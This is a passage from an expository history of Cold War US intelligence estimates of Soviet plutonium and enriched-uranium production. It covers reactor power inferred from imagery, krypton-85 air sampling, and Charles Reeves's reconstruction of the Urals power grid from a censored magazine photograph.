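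People who had seen the film reported between two and five cooling towers. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing to count them himself and saw four, one of which was apparently a spare. The three working towers could remove about 600 megawatts of heat. Adding the plant's 100 megawatts of electricity gives a reactor heat output of about 700 megawatts and an efficiency of about 14 percent.

Charles Reeves, who collected Soviet books and journals on electric power, checked this against the turbines. He knew from published drawings that Soviet turbine halls had a beam every 6 meters, which gave the photo interpreters a scale for measuring the machines in the film. He found a matching picture in a Soviet journal from November 1957. It showed the low-pressure end of a turbine built in Kharkov. That end ran on steam at about 108°C, and the station had no sign of a high-pressure end.

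An efficiency of 22 percent is very hard to believe with steam at 108°C. Even a perfect engine running between that temperature and a condenser at 30°C could turn only about 20 percent of the heat into electricity.

Finally, Jack Lundin, who had taken over from McKeon, worked out how much water flowed through the reactor. The Soviets had published the maximum temperature of the fuel rods, 220°C. The 1957 pictures also showed a discharge line from the main pump house, so the operators could either recirculate the same water or pump in cold water and discharge it hot after it had passed through the steam generators.

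The analysts estimated the flow at about 42,000 gallons, apparently per minute. At that rate, recirculated water would warm by about 63°C in the core and remove 700 megawatts of heat, while cold water could warm by about 153°C and remove 1,700 megawatts. The station would generate 100 megawatts of electricity in either case.

For a year with 300 full days, the results differ widely:

| Basis for the estimate | Thermal power | Plutonium per year |
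|---|---|---|
| Soviet efficiency figure of 22 percent | 455 megawatts | 123 kg |
| Recirculated cooling water | 700 megawatts | 189 kg |
| Cold water pumped in and discharged | 1,700 megawatts | 459 kg |

Lowenhaupt writes that the team deduced the reactor's technical characteristics with "very great precision indeed". That is fair for its dimensions, but the team had only narrowed its plutonium estimate to two values, one almost two and a half times the other. Which value was correct depended on how the operators ran the pumps.

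Later evidence is mixed. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* describes the four Tomsk reactors that also made electricity as having closed cooling circuits, which supports the lower figure for the early years. But it assumes that their power later rose to about 2,000 megawatts, and it reports that each eventually generated 200 megawatts of electricity instead of 100.

The analysts were right about the station's purpose. The Soviets presented it in 1958 as purely a power station, but the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee acknowledged in 1981 that its reactors also made plutonium for warheads. The Soviets did not reveal that it was at Tomsk until 1990.

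### What the images could not show

Power upgrades like those at Reactor A may hardly change the building. New pumps or larger pipes might reveal an upgrade, but better fuel cladding or a higher permitted temperature would not. The United States had also upgraded its own reactors at Hanford. It designed the first four for 250 megawatts, and by 1964 it had raised every graphite reactor at the site to at least 2,090 megawatts. An analyst who kept using the original figure for one of the early reactors would have underestimated its power by a factor of more than eight.

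The number of days a reactor runs at full power is just as hard to determine from images. Reactors stop for refueling, repairs and accidents, and new ones often run badly. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* assumes that each Soviet reactor achieved 40 percent of its possible output in its first year, 60 percent in its second and 80 percent after that, to be reasonably consistent with experience at Hanford. At those rates, a 2,000-megawatt reactor would produce about 260 kilograms of plutonium in its first year, 390 in its second and 530 in each later year.

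Even after the Soviet Union had opened up, researchers outside the government could only estimate Russian plutonium. Diakov notes that their estimates were uncertain because they relied on assumptions about each reactor's power history.

Images also could not show how much of a reactor's output was tritium, so US estimates counted plutonium and tritium together as plutonium equivalent. A plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom, so the neutrons that would make a kilogram of plutonium can make only about 12.5 grams of tritium. A US estimate from about 1961, which *The Soviet Nuclear Program* summarizes, used the round figure of 10 grams of tritium per kilogram of plutonium.

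### Hiding reactors from the air

The Soviets moved their first plutonium complex, Kyshtym, to Lake Kyzyltash, where its heat went into the lake. This avoided the steam that had worried Kurchatov, and it also left analysts with no cooling towers to count. At Tomsk, the cooling towers had revealed that an efficiency figure was false.

The Soviet government also banned all flights over its critical nuclear sites and put the sites on a priority list for air defense. Bukharin writes that the first aircraft to fly over the Kyshtym complex was the U-2 piloted by Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. A missile brought it down shortly afterwards near Sverdlovsk, and the United States never got its pictures.

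The United States then turned to satellites, which the Soviet Union could not shoot down. In 1967 the KGB reported that it had done significant work to camouflage nuclear weapon depots from satellites. In 1973 the Soviet government set up a State Technical Commission to coordinate defenses against all kinds of technical espionage.

A reactor complex with its own railroad, power lines and city was hard to camouflage. US intelligence agencies similarly judged, in a mid-1960s National Intelligence Estimate titled *Soviet Capabilities for Concealing Strategic Weapon Programs*, that the Soviets had not managed to hide any large-scale deployment of missiles or other strategic weapons, and that they mainly tried to hide exact locations and technical characteristics. The most important technical characteristic of a plutonium plant was its reactor power.

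### Krasnoyarsk-26

At Krasnoyarsk-26, the Soviets put three reactors 200 to 250 meters inside a mountain beside the Yenisey river. The reactors started in 1958, 1961 and 1964, and the plant that extracted their plutonium was in the same tunnels. The tunnels were meant to protect the site from nuclear attack, and they also hid everything that McKeon had measured at Tomsk.

US analysts knew early on that the Soviets were building something there. In 1951 a defector reported that many trainloads of mining equipment had gone to the site from the Soviet uranium mines in East Germany, and he believed the purpose was to mine uranium. By 1952 the administrative centers in the area no longer appeared in an official Soviet listing. A returned German prisoner who had worked on the construction had heard of many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels.

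Early in 1957 a US camera balloon that had drifted across the Soviet Union turned up in the Aleutian Islands. It had photographed a new city and what looked like a vast mining enterprise. Lowenhaupt recounts that heavy cloud covered the site during the U-2 flight that August, so the flight did not reveal what the site was for.

The analysts also had a witness from 1957, probably another returned prisoner. In the CIA report that Burr published, this person described eight watchtowers, a plant entirely underground, and "tremendous heat" rising from the elevator shaft. The heat must have come from something other than a reactor, because none was running there until August 1958.

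The US estimate from about 1961 still listed only Kyshtym and Tomsk as identified plutonium sites. Analysts thought there might be others but judged the evidence insufficient. By then the first reactor at Krasnoyarsk-26 had been running for about three years. According to Bukharin, analysts had correctly identified the site by 1965, so they had known about the construction for well over a decade before they could be confident that the site made plutonium.

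Satellites let interpreters watch the surface year after year. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), which uses the CIA's name for the site, describes a strip of housing and industry about 8.5 nautical miles long. The center's interpreters found a main electrical substation that was probably under construction in 1956, and two 35-kilovolt lines running to the underground area. They also traced steam pipes from two heating plants to the tunnel entrances and dated the second plant to 1962 or 1963.

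These signs were good evidence that a large underground plant existed and was growing, but poor evidence of how much plutonium it made. The power lines supplied pumps, fans and lighting, whose electricity use would not indicate a reactor's heat output.

The excavated rock was no better a guide, because the roughly 7 million cubic meters that workers eventually dug out made room for workshops, laboratories and the separation plant as well as the reactors. The rock also looked like mine waste, as the defector had expected.

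Housing was also misleading because the plutonium combine shared its closed city with a satellite manufacturer, and each employed about 11,000 people. Anyone estimating plutonium production from the number of apartments would have counted the satellite workers too. The interpreters noticed a large walled industrial site in the city, which may well have been the satellite factory, but they could not tell what it made, even by watching the rail cars going in and out.

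The most promising sign of the reactors' power was the heat they released into the river. The two older reactors took water from the Yenisey, passed it through the core once and returned it hot. The third had a closed circuit and released its heat through a separate discharge. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* describes Landsat satellite images from 1989 that show both streams of warm water. In principle, an analyst could calculate the reactors' power from these images. Two reactors of 2,000 megawatts each would warm 100 cubic meters of water a second by almost 10°C.

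An image of this kind shows how warm the surface is and how far the warm water spreads, but not how much water is coming out of the pipe. The same patch could come from a small flow of very hot water or a larger flow of cooler water. The photographic satellites of the 1960s did not measure temperature.

The river also carried radioactivity. Water that passes straight through a reactor picks up chromium-51, and in 1990 scientists could trace the contamination for more than 800 kilometers downstream. Because chromium-51 has a half-life of about 28 days, a water sample would have shown that a reactor had been running recently, but someone would have had to collect it in a region closed to foreigners since 1948.

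The reactors' size became easier to judge only in December 1991, when *Pravda* printed a photograph of the floor above one of them. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* used the photograph much as McKeon had used the film from Geneva, and estimated that one or two of the reactors were about as big as the Kyshtym reactors with 2,001 channels. It still had to assume that each ran at about 2,000 megawatts. It also reported that the three reactors had never made tritium, which no outside observer could have known from the surface.

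During the Cold War, analysts had to estimate plutonium production at the hidden reactors of Krasnoyarsk-26 largely by analogy and subtraction. They could assume that the Soviets had put reactors like those at Tomsk inside the mountain, which gave a plausible figure but no independent evidence for it. Or they could estimate total Soviet production from the krypton-85 in the air, which reflected reprocessing at all Soviet sites, and subtract what the reactors at Kyshtym and Tomsk seemed able to produce. Any error in the estimated power of the visible reactors then caused an opposite error in the estimate for Krasnoyarsk-26. In the US estimate from about 1961, analysts acknowledged that the available evidence led to different figures for Soviet plutonium production.

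## Krypton-85 in the air as a measure of plutonium

Even the separation plant inside the mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26 released krypton-85 into the air. Analysts could measure the gas, subtract what other countries had released, and estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had separated, including at plants they had not found.

### Why krypton-85 is a good tracer

About three of every thousand fissions produce an atom of krypton-85, according to a reference page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Nearly all of it stays in the fuel until someone dissolves it. Krypton is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything, ordinary filters do not stop it, and rain does not wash it out of the air. Its half-life is 10.8 years, which means only about 6 percent decays each year, so the gas has time to spread around the world.

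Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, explains why other fission products are much worse tracers than krypton-85. Xenon isotopes decay within days, before the fuel reaches the reprocessing plant. Filters catch most of the iodine and nearly all of the cesium. Fuel that contains 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium holds about nine times as much radioactivity in cesium-137 as in krypton-85, but in routine operation a plant releases all of the krypton and only about three billionths of the cesium.

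*Update and improvement of the global krypton-85 emission inventory* (Ahlswede, Hebel and colleagues, 2013) found that power reactors, naval reactors and isotope factories emit little krypton-85 compared with large reprocessing plants.

### From krypton to kilograms

A reactor needs about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions to produce one megawatt-day of heat. Every thousand fissions produce three atoms of krypton-85, so a megawatt-day yields about 8 × 10¹⁸ atoms, with an activity of 16.5 billion becquerels (radioactive decays per second). The same megawatt-day makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium. Each kilogram of plutonium therefore comes with about 18 trillion becquerels (18 terabecquerels) of krypton-85.

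Published figures for military fuel are a little lower:

| Fuel | Krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Heavy-water production reactor, at discharge (Schoeppner) | 17 terabecquerels |
| Tomsk production reactors, after 120 days (*Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*) | 17 terabecquerels |
| British-type graphite reactor, after one year (Schoeppner, from UN nuclear agency data) | 14 terabecquerels |
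| Soviet power-reactor fuel, after three years (*Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*) | 29 terabecquerels |
| Light-water power reactor, at discharge (Schoeppner) | at least 32 terabecquerels |

Fuel from power stations releases more krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium because it stays in the reactor much longer. Krypton-85 keeps building up during that time, while the reactor burns part of the plutonium it has made.

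Separating one tonne of weapon-grade plutonium releases about 17 petabecquerels of krypton-85. The atmosphere has a volume of about 4 × 10¹⁸ cubic meters at standard temperature and pressure, so the release adds about 4 millibecquerels to each cubic meter of air once the gas has mixed evenly.

Measurements support the volume figure. EPFL puts the amount of krypton-85 in the atmosphere in 2009 at 5,500 petabecquerels, which works out to 1.4 becquerels per cubic meter. *High-precision 81Kr dating overcomes radiocarbon limits in Late Pleistocene groundwater* reports the activity of commercial krypton bought in 2018. After correction for decay and for krypton's small share of air, that activity corresponds to about 1.5 becquerels per cubic meter.

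Analysts can estimate one country's annual plutonium output from the krypton-85 in the air. They calculate the total amount of krypton-85 by multiplying its average concentration by the volume of the atmosphere, then repeat the calculation a year later. They add the amount that decayed during the year to the increase, which gives the total released worldwide. They then subtract releases from every other country and from civilian plants, and divide the remainder by 17 terabecquerels per kilogram of plutonium.

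The example below uses invented figures, but the starting amount is close to EPFL's estimate of 1,961 petabecquerels for 1973.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Concentration at the start and end of the year | 500 and 525 millibecquerels per cubic meter |
| Krypton-85 in the atmosphere | 2,000 and 2,100 petabecquerels |
| Increase | 100 petabecquerels |
| Decay during the year | 132 petabecquerels |
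| Total released worldwide | 232 petabecquerels |
| Known releases outside the Soviet Union | 190 petabecquerels |
| Soviet release | 42 petabecquerels |
| Soviet plutonium separated | 2.5 tonnes |

The Soviet estimate depends heavily on the figure subtracted for other countries. If that figure is wrong by 10 percent, the estimate changes by 1.1 tonnes, so it could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.6 tonnes.

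To estimate cumulative production, analysts also need old measurements. By the end of 1983, about five sixths of the krypton-85 released in 1955 had decayed, so a tonne of plutonium separated in 1955 added only 0.7 millibecquerels to each cubic meter of air in 1983. An analyst with only the 1983 measurement would have found it very hard to distinguish that tonne's contribution from errors in the rest of the calculation.

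### The first measurements

When the nuclear age began, the air contained almost no krypton-85. According to EPFL, natural sources maintain only about 0.09 petabecquerels worldwide, the amount a plant would release by separating about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

In *The radioactivity of atmospheric krypton in 1949–1950*, Turkevich, Winsberg and colleagues (1997) reported measurements they had made in a University of Chicago basement almost half a century earlier. A liter of krypton from the air produced fewer than 5 decays a minute in the mid-1940s and around 100 by the late 1940s. Krypton makes up only about one part per million of air, so extracting a liter takes at least about 880 cubic meters of air.

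A hundred decays a minute per liter of krypton is equivalent to about 1.9 millibecquerels per cubic meter of air. If the gas had mixed evenly around the world, that concentration would correspond to about 450 kilograms of separated plutonium, nearly all of it American. The first Soviet production reactor would have made about 27 kilograms in a year if it ran for 300 days at its design power of 100 megawatts. Reprocessing that fuel would have raised the concentration by only about 6 percent. US analysts knew how much plutonium their own country had separated, but to identify the Soviet contribution they would also have had to know very precisely how the American krypton had spread.

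Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* describes a Defense Department panel's review from July 1951. The panel gave krypton-85 high priority and also wanted to find ways to locate Soviet plants, but it acknowledged how little anyone knew about the gas's distribution in the atmosphere. That March, AFOAT-1, the Air Force office responsible for detecting foreign nuclear activity, had pointed out that other countries were also starting to make plutonium, so analysts had to subtract those countries' krypton-85 to estimate Soviet production.

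The US government could ask Britain and Canada about their own krypton releases. *Some Considerations in Support of the Technical Cooperation Program*, a US paper from about 1953, says that British information had been of "great advantage" to the krypton program. It adds that the British had developed a process for dissolving fuel that would let a plant retain its krypton. A Soviet plant with such a process could have hidden its output from air sampling altogether.

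Nuclear tests then made the subtraction harder. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Forty-second Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1954) show that officials expected to decide soon whether to keep the krypton program, because weapon tests were adding so much of the gas. A megaton of fission can produce as much krypton-85 as separating about 50 kilograms of plutonium. The largest US test that year got about 10 megatons from fission, so it may have released as much krypton-85 as separating 250 to 500 kilograms of plutonium, depending on which material fissioned. By comparison, Soviet reactors totaling 750 megawatts would have made about 200 kilograms of plutonium in a year.

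The commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, also asked whether the United States could exchange the relevant information with the British without revealing weapons information. The exchange risked revealing it because subtracting the krypton from a test requires knowing how much of the explosion came from fission.

### Collecting the air

From 1945 to 1958, the United States and Britain worked together to measure Soviet plutonium production, mostly by sampling air. In 1949 they held two trials at Hanford, the US plutonium site. In one, Operation Bluenose, the operators released krypton-85 so the teams could test their methods on a known source.

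According to Schoeppner, Britain also equipped Canberra bombers to collect air over the Soviet Union. The aircraft flew from Australia and usually sampled at more than 6 kilometers. A compressor in the bomb bay, driven by air from the engines, filled pressure bottles that the crews sent to Britain for analysis. Sampling at that height was safer and also more accurate, because gas from a plant takes about a week to rise that far and mixes on the way, so a fresh plume is less likely to dominate the sample. The British program ended in 1958, when both governments concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for virtually any war plan, but similar flights continued well into the 1960s.

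The documents that Burr collected show how widely the Americans sampled:

| Date of document | Method |
|---|---|
| May 1960 | U-2 flights called Project Crowflight, with "weather research" as the cover story |
| January 1962 | Refrigerator-sized samplers, small enough to run inside US embassies and consulates without the host government's approval |
| September 1965 | Project Quick Dip, flights from an air base in Argentina |

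The flights from Argentina make sense because all the known reprocessing plants were in the Northern Hemisphere. To calculate a worldwide total, analysts had to know how much krypton-85 had crossed the equator, which samples from the south would show.

The government kept the resulting plutonium estimates secret. Burr writes that the CIA withheld its figures for the Soviet weapons stockpile even when it released the intelligence estimates that contained them, and that agencies seldom declassified the data from the detection system. The declassified documents show that the United States took krypton-85 very seriously, but not how accurate its official estimates were.

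### The open estimate of 1986

Researchers outside the government could do the same calculation with published measurements. In *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (1986), Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi of Princeton University used the average concentration of krypton-85 in the Northern Hemisphere over time. They corrected for decay and subtracted releases from known sources outside the Soviet Union, mainly US plutonium production.

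The Soviet Union had released an estimated 60 million curies of krypton-85 by the end of 1983, give or take 10 million. This is about 2,200 petabecquerels. At 17 terabecquerels per kilogram of plutonium, it corresponds to 131 tonnes of plutonium, with a range of 109 to 152 tonnes. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the margin of about 22 tonnes in either direction is equivalent to about 5,400 warheads.

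The choice of conversion factor matters almost as much as the margin. A later update added 26 tonnes for production from 1984 to 1991 and put the upper limit at about 140 tonnes, give or take 20. That implies only about 114 tonnes by the end of 1983, which corresponds to a conversion factor of 19.5 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium. Diakov's reconstruction of about 130 tonnes by 1994 is well within the update's range.

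The krypton figure is an upper bound on plutonium for weapons because it includes krypton from other activities, such as Soviet civilian reprocessing. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* calculates that in 1992 the civilian plant at Chelyabinsk-65 released 810,000 curies of krypton-85 and separated 1.04 tonnes of plutonium. An analyst who mistook this for military reprocessing would have overestimated plutonium for weapons by about 1.8 tonnes. The same source gives about 1 tonne of plutonium and only 450,000 curies for the military plant at Tomsk-7 that year.

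Submarine fuel causes a similar error. It contains highly enriched uranium with little uranium-238, so reprocessing it releases krypton-85 but recovers almost no plutonium.

Tritium production also inflates the plutonium estimate, because the fissions that supply its neutrons leave krypton-85 in the fuel too. If the Soviet tritium inventory grew to about 37 kilograms over four decades, the neutrons needed to build it up and replace what decayed could have made about 6 tonnes of plutonium instead.

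Finally, the krypton figure includes the plutonium that Soviet plants lost to waste.

### Errors in the other direction

A krypton estimate can understate the plutonium that reactors produced if some of their fuel is still in storage. The first reactor at Tomsk, for example, ran for at least 21 months before the separation plant there was finished. If the operators kept all its fuel on site, air samples from those months gave no sign of its plutonium.

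Even after reprocessing began, analysts would have somewhat underestimated the amount of plutonium if the fuel had been stored for a long time, because fuel loses about 27 percent of its krypton-85 in five years. The effect is small for ordinary military production, because producers who want plutonium quickly have no reason to store fuel that long. After 120 days, the loss is only about 2 percent.

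A plant that captured its krypton would cause a much larger error. Schoeppner describes cryogenic equipment that can remove 99 to 99.9 percent of the gas by cooling the exhaust until the krypton separates out. The equipment is expensive and can be dangerous, because ozone may build up inside and explode. US and Japanese plants have tested it, but no plant is believed to use it routinely. The Soviet separation plant vented all its krypton, so there is little reason to think that deliberate capture distorted the Cold War estimates.

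### How evenly the gas mixes

Krypton-85 travels around the globe at middle latitudes in a few weeks, but air takes about a year to cross between the hemispheres. As long as the northern plants keep releasing krypton-85, northern air contains more of it than southern air. If the difference is 10 percent, an analyst who uses northern samples for the whole world will overestimate the total by about 5 percent. In the worked example, a steady error of that size would add about 0.7 tonnes to the annual Soviet figure of 2.5 tonnes.

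Researchers can now correct for this much better. *Krypton-85 datasets of the northern and southern hemisphere* (Kersting, Schlosser and colleagues, 2020) compiles about 8,000 measurements taken over the previous 60 years at four northern and seven southern stations.

Measurements from stations within one hemisphere can also differ. Korsakov and Tertyshnik (2013), in *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere*, measured krypton that industrial plants had separated from air over European Russia between 1971 and 1995. Their results were 15 percent lower than those from Western Europe. One likely reason is that the Western European stations were closer to the large French and British plants, though differences in calibration could also contribute. A 15 percent error in the average concentration would have changed the Soviet figure in the worked example by about 2 tonnes, which is most of that figure.

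These errors matter less for a cumulative estimate than for a single year, because the random ones partly cancel over time. A constant bias or a wrong figure for another country's releases does not cancel.

### Sensitivity today

Civilian reprocessing has made it much harder to estimate a country's military plutonium from the worldwide total of krypton-85. Turkevich and colleagues report that the French plant at La Hague released 180 petabecquerels of the gas in 1994, as much as would come from separating about 10.6 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. That tonnage is more than three times the average annual Soviet production implied by the figure of 26 tonnes for 1984 to 1991. A 2 percent error in the La Hague figure would shift an estimate of weapon-grade plutonium by about 210 kilograms.

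The total amount of krypton-85 in the atmosphere leveled off in about 2005 at nearly three times its 1973 level. Better instruments have not solved this problem, because neither the standard method nor the newer one can identify which plant an atom came from. *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology* describes the standard method, in which a station passes 10 cubic meters of air over very cold charcoal for a week and recovers about 5 milliliters of krypton. A laboratory then counts the decays, with an uncertainty of about 3 percent. Newer instruments use lasers to trap and count individual krypton-85 atoms, so they may need only one or two liters of air and a few hours.

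Krypton-85 remains useful close to a plant, where its plume stands out from the background. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* (2007) concludes from field tests that monitors can reliably detect small reprocessing plants about 100 kilometers downwind. But distance is only part of the problem, as the rates that Schoeppner collected show:

| Distance from the plant | Smallest detectable rate of plutonium separation |
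|---|---|
| 0.7 km (Karlsruhe, Germany) | 2 grams a week |
| 5 km (Karlsruhe) | 40 grams a week |
| 40 km (Karlsruhe) | 200 grams a week |
| 60 km (Tokai, Japan) | 6,300 grams a week |
| 130 km (Karlsruhe) | 1,000 grams a week |

The wind explains why a station 60 kilometers from Tokai did worse than one 130 kilometers from Karlsruhe. Kemp and Schlosser (2008), in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, used measurements from Tsukuba to set a detection limit of 0.14 becquerels per cubic meter above the background. A country would have to separate about 33 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium to raise the worldwide average by that much. Separating a few kilograms can raise the concentration by the same amount at a nearby monitor, but only if the wind carries the plume past it.

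Schoeppner considers remote monitoring suitable for confirming that a known plant has shut down, but not for measuring how much plutonium it separates, because wind and release times vary so much. Inspectors could also look for a secret plant by sampling air at random places. Schoeppner calculates that they would need about 50 samples a day for a 90 percent chance of detecting significant reprocessing in an area of 10 million square kilometers, roughly the size of the United States or China. For a plant that separates only one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year, they would need about 150 samples a day.

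## Estimating enriched uranium from electric power

Analysts could not use krypton-85 to estimate production of highly enriched uranium (HEU), because an enrichment plant does not split atoms and so makes none of the gas. But a gaseous diffusion plant uses an enormous amount of electricity. The United States built its first one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly because government coal and hydroelectric stations there could supply it, according to the newsletter Science for Democratic Action (2005). Soviet plants also needed large power supplies, and power stations and transmission lines are hard to hide.

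### From megawatts to kilograms

Most of the electricity in a diffusion plant drives compressors, which have to restore the pressure of the gas after every barrier. The machines run day and night at a nearly constant load. If a plant doubles its number of machines without changing their design, it uses twice the electricity and does twice the separative work. An analyst can therefore estimate output in two steps:

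SWU = electricity used ÷ electricity per SWU

HEU (kilograms) = SWU ÷ SWU per kilogram of HEU

A plant that draws 1,000 megawatts all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a typical figure for the later US diffusion plants, it would produce about 3.5 million SWU. At 200 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for roughly 17 tonnes of 90 percent HEU.

The answer changes a great deal if the machines are less efficient, and somewhat less if the operators choose a different tails assay:

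| Electricity per SWU | Separative work in a year | HEU at 0.3 percent tails | HEU at 0.2 percent tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 kilowatt-hours | 3.5 million SWU | 18.2 tonnes | 15.4 tonnes |
| 5,000 kilowatt-hours | 1.75 million SWU | 9.1 tonnes | 7.7 tonnes |
| 10,000 kilowatt-hours | 0.88 million SWU | 4.5 tonnes | 3.9 tonnes |

All six HEU figures are for the same plant with the same power supply. An analyst who knew exactly how much power the plant received but nothing about its machines could misestimate its HEU output by a factor of four or more.

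In the 1950s, however, analysts did not know the power supply either, so they started there.

### Two ways to find the power

The CIA's Nuclear Energy Division gave much of this work to Charles Reeves, who later helped analyze the turbines in the Geneva film. He had controlled the flow of electricity around Boston for the Boston Edison Company, and he could read Russian technical literature. His job was to collect information on power stations and transmission lines near the Soviet atomic sites and work out how many megawatts flowed to each site.

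CIA economists also tried estimating how much electricity a whole region generated and subtracting what its ordinary industry and towns used. The remainder presumably went to the atomic plants. In a large region, a small percentage error can produce a large error in the result. If ordinary customers use 5,500 megawatts and a diffusion plant uses 1,000, a 10 percent error in the estimate for ordinary customers changes the estimate for the plant by 550 megawatts.

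Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, recalls that managers had considerable doubt that either method, or both together, would ever give reliable figures.

The Urals were the most important region to get right because they contained the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neivinsk and an unidentified atomic complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. Soviet censors reviewed everything published about electric power in the area, and foreigners could visit only a few cities. The only serious accounts of the whole network available to Reeves were two intelligence reports that Germans wrote for their general staff in 1944.

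### The photograph in *Ogonëk*

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet illustrated magazine. The picture showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals power system. A board on the wall had what looked like a diagram of the main power stations, the substations and the lines between them.

Reeves jokingly suggested that the picture contained exactly what they were looking for, and Lowenhaupt took him seriously. Reeves then pointed out that the censor had covered the names and meters with tape, that part of the board was missing, and that he knew nobody in the United States or Britain who could read the symbols. They argued about it for days.

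The arguments reduced the puzzle to questions they could answer. They needed to know whether the board covered only Sverdlovsk or the whole Urals, whether it included small local lines or only the big ones at 110 and 220 kilovolts, which way was north, and what the dots on the substations stood for. If the dots were transformers, Reeves could estimate the power passing through a substation by counting them. If they were switches, he would have to calculate it from the transmission lines and the output of the power stations.

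Reeves began with a long rectangle in the lower left corner. Its pattern of outgoing lines matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm that he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. That station was unusual in having 24 small generators. Lowenhaupt objected that a meter hid the number of generators on the board. Reeves dismissed the objection because a board that long had to have many of them.

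Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to South, a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the Chelyabinsk area. Reeves could trace those lines on the board and name the stations they connected. He counted what seemed to be eight generators at a power station outside Chelyabinsk and five at another north of Sverdlovsk. A British delegation that visited both stations in 1957 had reported the same numbers.

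He concluded from this that he was probably reading the generator symbols correctly. He also now knew that the board showed the main lines of the whole region, with north on the left and east at the top.

### Filling in the grid

Reeves needed three more months to understand the details and another two to work out what they implied. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt thought this count might be low.

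One of the most useful references was a short 1948 report on a three-day conference in Moscow about expanding power in the Urals. Reeves treated it as a plan for supplying the atomic industry, and it proved a good guide. In late 1958 the Soviets also published a book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the region, which included a diagram of the network in 1945.

Even so, he did not know the location of South Substation to within 20 miles. It was the only Sverdlovsk substation he had firmly identified on the board, and for a while he had to consider that its name was a cover for the substation at the diffusion plant. Then a photograph from a camera balloon that had drifted over the Urals showed that the lines from Kama ran much farther south than he had expected. South Substation therefore had to be well south of Sverdlovsk and could not be the substation at the diffusion plant, which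 was north of the city. In another balloon photograph, the width of a cleared strip through the forest suggested that two 110-kilovolt lines ran along it.

The supply to Verkh-Neivinsk was harder to trace because the lines leaving Nizhnyaya Tura were outside the picture. Soviet journals had mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the board showed only one arriving at South Substation from the north. The anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neivinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk.

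He concluded that two lines ran to the diffusion plant and that only one of them continued to the city. He had also found another copy of the *Ogonëk* photograph that showed slightly more of the top of the board, and inferred from it that Verkh-Neivinsk had a 220-kilovolt substation.

A balloon later recovered in Iceland had photographed the same route. The power lines bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the diffusion plant and the unidentified complex nearby. Analysts had guessed this after the German scientists identified Verkh-Neivinsk, but now they had good evidence.

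### The figures of April 1959

With the grid mapped, Reeves could calculate the power flows. The power entering any substation has to equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. If an analyst knows roughly what the power stations produce, what the towns use and how the lines connect them, the rest must go to the undisclosed customer. This is still subtraction, but there is less room for error because it covers a few stations and lines instead of an entire region.

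In April 1959 Reeves gave three estimates:

| Site | Estimated power | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neivinsk, diffusion plant | 1,000 megawatts | plus or minus 15 percent |
| Kyshtym, plutonium complex | 150 megawatts | plus or minus 30 percent |
| Nizhnyaya Tura, unidentified complex | up to 100 megawatts | none given |

Seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied Verkh-Neivinsk. Its 1,000 megawatts was about half of what Oak Ridge used.

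Only the electricity figure for Verkh-Neivinsk was much use for estimating fissile material. The electricity supplied to Kyshtym and Krasnoyarsk-26 did not indicate how much heat their reactors produced. The complex near Nizhnyaya Tura was Sverdlovsk-45, which made HEU until the late 1950s, according to Bukharin. Podvig reports that it used electromagnets to do this, so the electricity needed per SWU in a diffusion plant would not have applied there.

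A U-2 photographed Verkh-Neivinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura in July 1959, and the pictures largely confirmed Reeves's map. The dots on the board were switches, as he had thought, and he had been right to calculate the power from lines and generating stations. Detailed study of the pictures indicated that his estimate of the diffusion plant's power supply was about 10 percent too high, which puts the actual supply at roughly 900 megawatts.

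Lowenhaupt rightly calls this "a truly remarkable achievement from a censored photograph". The U-2 pictures gave analysts a much better view of the substations, but they still had to infer the power. Cloud covered Kyshtym that day, so they could not check the figure for the plutonium complex.

Reeves's estimate also covered the power supply at only roughly one point in time. He used the number of generators in service at Verkhniy Tagil, a power station near the diffusion plant, to date the magazine photograph to between mid-1957 and July 1958. To estimate the total stock of HEU, analysts needed the supply for every earlier year as well, so Reeves and the economists spent another year reconstructing it for 1947 to 1957.

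That work mattered because the plant had grown quickly. Podvig estimates its capacity at about 0.01 million SWU a year at the start, 0.06 million after a second unit opened in 1952 or 1953, and 0.9 million at the end of 1957. If capacity rose fairly steadily as later units were added, the plant produced about 2 million SWU from 1950 through 1957. Multiplying the final capacity by eight years gives 7.2 million, more than three times as much.

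### Power lines from space

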